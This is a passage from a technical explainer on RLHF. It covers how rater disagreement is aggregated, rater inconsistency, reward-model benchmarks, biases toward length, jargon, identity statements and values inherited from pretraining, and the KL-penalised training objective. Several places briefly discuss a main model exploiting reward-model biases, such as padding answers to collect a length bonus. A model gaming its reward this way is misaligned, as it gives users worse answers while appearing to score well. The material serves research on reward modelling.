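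The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons are enough in special cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Regression on numerical ratings recovers the average if the ratings measure benefit on a common scale. Averaging gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which would help the poorer students but could be dangerous in other cases.

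### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for a response, which can show where raters are likely to disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. One predicts a mean and a variance, and the other predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. They trained both on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Neither model's input included which instruction the rater had received.

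They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The version with fixed levels did so for 32.1% when the researchers compared average scores, but for 13.4% when they compared scores near the bottom of each response's predicted range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The predicted range made the improvement on jailbreaks possible, but the researchers still had to choose to be cautious when the instructions conflicted.

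Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real disagreements between raters. They found that an ordinary reward model's scores for two responses were no closer together when raters were divided. Ordinary models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 at telling divided pairs from pairs with broad agreement, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on every rater's judgement instead of the majority's made little difference. Their distributional models scored between 0.58 and 0.65, and the best of them on each dataset predicted individual choices about as accurately as the ordinary models. The distributional models are useful for finding some contested prompts, but they would miss many, and someone has to decide what the main model should do with those they find.

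### Which voting rules the loss breaks

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, tests voting rules against axioms, which are conditions a reasonable rule should meet. Pareto optimality requires A to rank above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the rule returns that ranking. Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency, as the example with three responses showed.

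Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both axioms when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. This is surprising because violating Pareto optimality means contradicting a preference that everyone shares.

Their counterexample is easier to follow with the two features named length and accuracy. Three responses have lengths of 2, 1 and 0 and accuracies of 1, 1 and 0. Most raters value both features equally, so they prefer the longest response, then the middle one, then the shortest. The rest care only about brevity, so they have the opposite order. The raters therefore split in the same proportions on every pair, and the best fit is three evenly spaced scores. The lengths are evenly spaced but the accuracies aren't, so the fitted score increases with length and doesn't depend on accuracy.

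Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response, too similar to the original to change the fit much. Suppose the copy of the shortest response is slightly shorter than the original, and its gain in accuracy is larger than the difference in length. Both groups prefer the copy, but the reward model scores it lower because it is shorter.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a reward model can still violate Pareto optimality when its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on its parameters. They attribute this to disagreement, which limits how large the score gaps can usefully become. The fit is then influenced most by common comparisons and comparisons between very different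 responses, at the expense of small differences that everyone agrees on.

They also found a way to restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums without changing the loss. Under some further assumptions, it works if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally in all directions in the feature space. Real comparison datasets don't meet this condition, but developers could get closer to it by choosing or reweighting pairs. Majority consistency can fail even when the condition is met.

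Ge and colleagues offer a different voting rule that satisfies both axioms, assuming a weighted sum of the features can reproduce each rater's ranking. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption and let each response's score deviate from the weighted sum by its own correction. They compute the smallest total correction that satisfies Pareto optimality and as many of the majority's choices as can be made consistent. The corrections apply only to responses that raters have already compared, so a deployed reward model can't use them. A second version therefore also penalises mistakes made by the weighted sum itself. On a dataset of deliberations, this version produced 16% fewer violations than the usual Bradley-Terry fit.

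The counterexamples show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Developers usually retrain the whole network, which changes the features. In theory, Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when scores can take any value. Large groups of raters also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axioms matter more when the "voters" are a few written principles, since a response that is better on every principle should clearly score higher.

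### Whether there is a preference to record

All these methods assume that raters' choices express preferences they actually hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of survey research. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may also form a preference on the spot, influenced by wording. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, even though the two are the same fact.

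Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these effects in two datasets where people gave scores out of 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. The prompt and response were identical in 44 of these inconsistent cases, and the researchers classified 25 of those as non-attitudes. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

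PluriHarms examined seven pairs of similar prompts rated by 100 people. It classified three of the pairs as equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

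These results show that some ratings are unstable, but they are weaker evidence about what to do about it. Someone who marks nearly everything as extremely harmful will look very consistent, so removing inconsistent raters may favour strict ones without making the ratings more accurate. Both datasets also use numerical scores, and people tend to be more consistent when they compare two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between responses of clearly different quality record real preferences, and that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

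Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistencies, which also appear among people who passed attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompt. They also argue that a more detailed statistical model of noise wouldn't be enough, because different problems need different remedies. Personalising a reward model makes little sense for someone without a stable preference. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the instructions need fixing, and checking each rater's consistency won't reveal the problem. The researchers suggest repeating a small share of items to detect unstable answers, which would take much less work than repeating them all.

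Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long exposure to distressing material, or other sustained stress, might also change which responses raters reward. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is more comforting. If rested raters split evenly while strained raters choose the comforting one 60% of the time, and each group supplies half the labels, the comforting response wins 55% of comparisons. The reward model then scores it about 0.2 higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't average out the effect, because the strained raters share it.

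It is still a hypothesis that strain affects raters' judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out predictions and an audit plan but have not measured any effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses, and public datasets rarely record working hours or what a rater saw earlier in the day. A developer could test the idea by giving raters some of the same pairs of responses at the start and end of a shift.

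### What raters are there to do

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on why developers asked people for their judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under evidence, they help establish something independent of the designers' opinions, such as a fact or a community's beliefs. Under authority, they decide on behalf of a wider population how the system should behave, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

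| Role of raters | Whom to choose | How to check their work | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare it with the designers' own labels | Treat it mostly as error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Measure agreement between raters | A majority vote may be reasonable |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect high agreement | Keep the share holding each view |
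| Authority | A random or representative sample | Don't expect high agreement | Use a procedure that can be defended as fair |

In practice, developers mix these roles. Ouyang and colleagues screened contractors for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful responses, which fits the evidence role. They also wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a chat room, which fits the extension role. High agreement among people recruited and trained this way is partly a result of the training, and it doesn't show that the public would agree with them.

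Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a suitable role for the raters of each one. A developer might ask doctors whether medical advice is correct, a representative panel what counts as offensive, and trained contractors whether a response follows company policy. The question should match the role. Raters provide evidence when asked whether most people would find a response offensive, but they are being asked to decide when the question is whether the system should be able to produce it.

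A representative panel corrects for the narrow range of people who usually do this work. But representation alone doesn't give the panel authority. On Coyne's account, the developer probably also has to agree to follow the panel's decisions. Either way, the developer still chooses the questions and the method of counting. A panel also doesn't remove the pooling problem. If it reproduces the population's 60/40 split exactly, the reward model still learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of the majority's preference.

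Another approach is to look for a response that both sides can accept. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a language model trained to write statements that groups with differing views could agree on. Participants agreed more strongly with statements from the full system, which used a reward model, than with those from a version with only supervised fine-tuning. The difference was small but statistically significant. This approach can work for a statement of shared opinion, but some choices, such as whether to answer a dangerous request, may leave little room for compromise.

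Written guidelines make it clearer to raters what the designers want, and publishing them would let others see what raters were told to reward, but companies rarely do this. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert notes that OpenAI released its full instructions for InstructGPT's raters but later deleted them. Companies now publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but outsiders mostly can't check whether raters followed their instructions, or whether the trained model reflects the instructions or the raters' choices.

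## How accurate reward models are and which biases they carry

Anyone with access to a company's reward model can test what it rewards by having it score responses whose relative quality they already know. This is more direct than reading the company's guidelines, from which people can learn little about what the model actually rewards.

### Held-out comparisons

The simplest test of a reward model uses comparisons that developers set aside before training. The model scores both responses in each comparison. Its accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it scores the rater's choice higher, and random guessing would average 50%.

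Even a perfect reward model wouldn't predict raters' choices with 100% accuracy. If each rater misjudges about 15% of pairs, a model that always scored the better response higher would match one rater's choices only about 85% of the time. If raters split 60/40 on a matter of taste, the best possible accuracy on that pair is 60%. An accuracy of 70% may therefore mean that the reward model is weak, or that no model could predict those raters much better.

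In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. All ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four measurements of each response (its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal) raised the best score to 0.84. These measurements helped the models predict the raters' choices, but didn't necessarily help them recognise good answers.

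Held-out comparisons can't separate these two abilities. Their labels come from the same raters as the training data, so a reward model that copies those raters' mistakes gets a higher accuracy.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Benchmarks let developers compare reward models trained on different data. The first such benchmark was *RewardBench* (2024), which Wang and colleagues used to compare their training methods. The reward model has to pick the better of two responses, so random guessing scores 50%. The prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that many of the response pairs came from existing chatbot tests, with labels that people checked by hand. Other pairs contrast a correct program with a buggy one, or test whether the reward model favours refusals only when they are appropriate.

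*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test after reward models had nearly solved the original. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests that people typed to chatbots. The highest average score in the paper was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters.

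| Domain | Prompts | What a right response does | Top model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as the request requires | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked, not a similar one | 98.4 |
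| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several correct answers | 81.2 |

The last domain uses prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise training might teach the main model to always say "red".

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, since RewardBench 2 usually compares the right response with three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that scores the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher because the three comparisons share the same right response.

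The answer key also contains judgements that people could dispute. Two language models decided which responses in the factuality domain were accurate, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of cases where they disagreed. A reward model that makes the same mistake as both of them would still be scored as correct. In the safety domain, one prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark counts only the refusal as correct.

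Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models to see what affects the score. Trained on the same comparisons, a reward model built on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.8%, while one built on the pretrained version scored 64.9%. Two passes through the data sometimes worked better than the usually recommended one, and eight of the 18 best combinations of starting model and data used two.

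### Whether the score predicts the trained model

A benchmark is useful to developers if reward models that score higher on it produce better main models. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

RewardBench 2 scores predict results well for best-of-n, where the reward model picks one of several responses and the main model doesn't change. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt with a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open language model, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They deliberately used a fairly weak main model because stronger ones got too many of the 16 responses right for the choice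 to matter much, so the correlation might be lower for a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used PPO to train the same Tülu model against each of 17 reward models, five of which are shown in the table. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

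| Reward model built on | Trained on | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu and Skywork comparisons | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu | Tülu comparisons, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu | Tülu comparisons with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu | Skywork comparisons only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork comparisons | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

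A very low benchmark score was a useful warning of poor results in PPO. But reward models that scored between about 50 and 69 gave nearly the same result if they came from the Tülu family and their training prompts resembled those used in PPO. The reward model based on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and gave the best best-of-16 result, yet it barely improved the main model. Tülu and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Other benchmarks also failed to predict this weak improvement.

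These runs used one main model and a narrow range of settings, so they don't show that a reward model from another family always produces poor training results, or why these ones did.

### Accurate but slow to teach

An accurate reward model can still train the main model poorly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the main model is likely to write. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the spread of these scores reward variance. It is the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score for that prompt, with more likely responses weighted more heavily.

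In a simplified main model that chooses among whole responses, each response has an adjustable number that sets its probability. Leaving aside the KL penalty, training changes that number in proportion to

(probability of the response) × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a reward model gives two equally likely responses scores of 1 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training pushes the better one up by 0.25 times the step size and the worse one down by the same amount. If another reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, each push is 0.005 times the step size, which is fifty times weaker. Both models rank the responses correctly, so both have 100% accuracy on this pair.

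Multiplying all the scores by fifty would solve the problem in this example, but not in general. A reward model might give gibberish −10 and every sensible response about 0.5. Its scores would be widely spread on a benchmark that included gibberish, but a main model that never writes gibberish would learn almost nothing from them.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time rises tenfold. They also proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one, which orders nearly every pair of responses wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest. The second proof applies to the simplified main model, and both proofs assume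 that training can calculate each step exactly.

The researchers used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and took the gold reward from an existing reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the main model and other sources. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the main model's responses (%) | Accuracy on other responses (%) |
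|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the main model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed version raised the gold reward more slowly than the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, it lost this advantage because the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. A later section covers this problem.

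After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from very few reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule. Accuracy still matters, because in a test of four public reward models, the one with the largest variance produced the biggest rise in its own score but was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise to match. Which of the four worked best also depended on the main model.

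None of this affects best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits the pattern Malik and colleagues found, but they didn't measure reward variance, so it isn't clear how much of their result it explains.

### Length, lists and jargon

Accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a reward model makes. The best-known source of error is length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Singhal and colleagues (2024), which found that raters' choices correlated with response length in the data used to train reward models. A reward model trained on such data can learn to score longer responses higher, even when the extra words add nothing.

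A correlation can't show whether length itself raises the score, because longer answers often contain more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, to avoid mistaking the general effects of rewriting for the effect of the feature. Three people also judged each pair.

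The four reward models tested had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and had all learned from the same Skywork collection of comparisons. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges more than half the time. Across all the features and models, including language models used as judges, the average disagreement was 39.4%.

A reward model's strong preference can match what people prefer. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The models chose the longer version less often, 60.1% of the time, but disagreed with people more often on those pairs.

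The researchers then looked for the features in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one response was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a score advantage of only about 0.18, but if two responses are otherwise equal, that advantage ranks the one with jargon first every time. This may partly explain why a slight tendency in the data becomes a strong one in the test.

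The test shows only how often a feature changes the order of two very similar responses, not how many points the feature is worth. A small bonus for jargon might rarely outweigh a real difference in quality, but during training the main model can collect that bonus on every response. The test also used only single English questions, and the vagueness questions were all about scientific topics, where vague answers are especially unhelpful. Further training on pairs that penalised the features reduced average disagreement to 32.5%. A later section discusses corrections of this kind.

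### Statements about who is speaking

A reward model's scores can also depend on a speaker's stated identity. Kumar, He and colleagues put "I am a woman." in front of one copy of a response and "I am a man." in front of another, then recorded which copy the reward model scored higher (*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, 2025). An unbiased model should score each copy higher about half the time.

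One of their reward models, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on pairs of comments from a Reddit legal advice forum, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better. It favoured the copy with "I am a woman." about 90% of the time, and "I am black." over "I am white." about 79% of the time. However, it also favoured "I am a man." over no statement in 93% of cases, so much of the effect seems to come from opening with any personal statement.

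Because the two copies differ only in the prefix, a tiny advantage could produce these lopsided results, as with jargon. A second test, which added a prefix to one or both of two different comments, better shows the size of the effect. Without prefixes, the reward model agreed with the upvotes 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse comment cut this by 18 points. When "I am a man." was added to the better comment as well, the drop was 9 points. The prefix therefore outweighed differences in content in many pairs.

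Reward models built on seven language models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, all showed large effects on this data. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias comes from the comparisons, not from the starting model. They acknowledge that the prefixes are artificial, since people rarely begin legal advice this way. Their reward models also read both responses at once, whereas the usual kind scores each response separately. The numbers may not carry over to ordinary reward models trained on paid raters' choices.

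### Scoring every possible word

The tests so far check for biases that researchers already suspected. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that can also reveal unexpected ones. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 possible answers, and one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. This exhaustive search is practical only for very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible answers by the size of the vocabulary.

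"Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens" tested ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The rankings differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. Asking about the worst thing ever instead changed how finely the scores distinguished among positive words and among negative words, much as framing affects people's judgements. The models also tended to score common tokens too high.

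Some reward models gave very low scores to words for groups of people, including gay people, Black people and Jews. One small Gemma-based model ranked a word for Black people near the bottom, alongside words for killers and massacres. Such words scored far below thousands of meaningless fragments, so their being odd answers to the question doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. If most training responses that mention a group are insults that raters rejected, a reward model could learn to lower the score for any mention of the group.

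### Values inherited from the starting model

In the same study, the choice of starting model accounted for about a quarter of the variation between the reward models' rankings. Two of the reward models came from one developer and were trained on the same comparisons. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored versions of "Freedom".

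Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated whether this was a coincidence. They used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how ten open reward models ranked the words.

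When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values rather than a general bias toward certain words. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart, a small to medium effect. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so even these models often ranked love and friendship near the top.

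A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both questions, which may mean that it gives those words higher scores whatever the question.

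The researchers then looked at the language models from which these reward models come. Among 82 nouns, Llama gave relatively higher probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words. This was true of the chat versions and also of the pretrained versions, which had not yet learned from any comparisons. To find the words on which two models differ most, the researchers used

½ × (p_Gemma + p_Llama) × (ln p_Llama − ln p_Gemma)

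where p is the probability that each model gives to a word. The first part keeps words that neither model would ever say from dominating the list. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure picked out all ten. Across all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" leaned more towards Llama than "Love" did. The gap generally grew with the size of the models.

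This evidence does not rule out that the public reward models differ because of how developers trained them. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from chat versions of Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data reduced the final gap, and offsetting it took about 100,000 comparisons.

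That amount wasn't enough for some starting models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters, favoured communion words more than the Gemma one did, and the difference persisted after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, also still differed widely after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

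A likely explanation is that ordinary comparisons contain little information about whether love matters more than freedom. Raters choose between two explanations or two pieces of code, and training does little to change how the network treats words that rarely affect those choices, so the model keeps the preferences it started with.

This evidence is limited. One-word answers to grand questions are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot for, although the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. The work covers three families of language model, and the controlled runs used only small models. Those runs also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, which might preserve more of the original values. The researchers didn't train a main model against any of these reward models, so this work doesn't show how much the difference would affect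 a finished chatbot's answers.

### How equal scores can lead to different training

Reward models with similar average scores can have different strengths. On RewardBench 2, two Skywork reward models averaged 75.5% and 75.3%. The first, built on a small Qwen model, scored nine points higher at judging whether a response followed precise instructions, while the second, built on a larger Gemma model, scored 14 points higher on prompts with several right answers. A main model trained with the first might follow instructions more exactly but give less varied answers.

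Two reward models can also have the same accuracy in every domain and still make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each gets 20% of pairs wrong, one at random and the other whenever the worse response is longer. The main model can exploit the second by making all its answers longer, but it has no such simple way to exploit the first.

Other differences between reward models don't affect accuracy. If no pair in a benchmark requires a choice between love and freedom, reward models with opposite leanings can get the same score. The spacing between scores doesn't affect accuracy either, except in the ties domain, but it does affect how quickly the main model learns. In the PPO experiments, the main model scored 59.8 when trained with a Tülu-based reward model that had scored 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but only 56.4 with a Llama-based one that had scored 69.4.

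A reward model may also favour text that resembles the output of its own starting model. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built from the same starting model ranked responses from that model or its relatives somewhat higher than other reward models did, whichever comparisons they had learned from. Two reward models with equal scores could therefore train the same main model towards different writing styles.

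For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own main model instead of downloading the reward model. This should reduce the mismatch between the two models, but it would also carry over any bias in the comparisons the recipe uses. For example, many of the top-scoring open reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, including the four that often disagreed with people about jargon.

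## How the scores change the main model

A reward model's bias towards jargon reaches users only if the main model learns it during training. How much of the bias it learns depends on how much higher the reward model scores answers with jargon than similar answers without it, and on how strongly developers penalize the main model for departing from its earlier behavior.

### The objective

For each prompt, training looks for the main model that maximises

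average r − β × K

Average r is the mean score of the main model's responses, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one. K is the KL divergence from the reference model, measured in nats, and β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat. If β is 0.1, a change that adds 5 nats to K raises average r − βK only if it raises average r by more than half a point. Developers average this quantity over a large collection of prompts.

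Without the penalty, the best main model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. It would write the same short story every time it was given the same request for one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it. They cite work on translation, dialogue and several other tasks in which training for reward alone made the text less fluent and less varied.

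*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the main model near responses that the reward model can score reliably, and also keeps its responses varied.

### The ideal solution

The best trade-off between score and distance has an exact formula. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

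p_ideal(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response, and Z is the sum of p_ref × exp(r/β) over every possible response to the prompt.

The proof takes only a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives

r(y) = β × ln(p_ideal(y) / p_ref(y)) + β × ln Z

Now put the right-hand side in place of r in the objective. K is the average of ln(p_main/p_ref), so the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

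average r − β × K = β × ln Z − β × (KL divergence of the main model from p_ideal)

The term β × ln Z doesn't depend on the main model. The remaining KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the main model matches p_ideal exactly, so p_ideal is the one best solution.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. The reference model is the starting belief about what to write, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and p_ideal is the updated belief. They think this describes the method better than reinforcement learning does, because the aim is to match a whole distribution of responses rather than find the single best one. They concede that the Bayesian interpretation offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

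Comparisons within a prompt can't fix the level of the scores, so a reward model might add five points to every poem written for the same prompt. This wouldn't change the ideal main model, because the formula's numerator and every term in Z would be multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. The formula also shows that training of this kind only reweights what the reference model can already write, so a response with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

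### Three responses

Suppose the reference model has three possible responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each product by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

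| | Score | Reference model | Ideal, β = 1 | Ideal, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average score | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| K in nats | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

With β at 1, the objective is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the unchanged reference model. Always giving response C would raise the average score to 2, but the penalty of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats would reduce the objective to 0.39, which is worse than not training the model.

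Halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. It squares each multiplier, so C's becomes exp(4), or about 55. The average score rises by another 0.41 points, but K nearly triples. Each further gain in score requires more nats than the last.

The value of β also determines how much training amplifies a majority preference among raters. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first, which gives a score gap of 0.41. With β at 1, the ideal main model also writes the first response 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4.1), or about 58, and the model writes the first response 98% of the time. Jargon's 54.4% win rate corresponds to a score advantage of 0.18, which at the same β would make the version with jargon about six times as likely as the one without. Values of β well below 1 are common, so training can make the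 model almost always write the response that a slight majority of raters prefer.

### The training loop

With three possible responses, anyone can compute Z by hand. But a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens each, so developers have to approximate the ideal solution from samples. They do this in a loop with five steps.

1. The main model writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
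2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The training program subtracts the penalty. For a single response this is β × ln(p_main/p_ref), which averages out to β × K. To find the two probabilities, the program runs the main model and the reference model over the same text and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens.
4. The program computes an advantage for each response, which is its penalised reward minus the reward the main model usually gets on that prompt.
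5. The program adjusts the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The main model then writes new responses.

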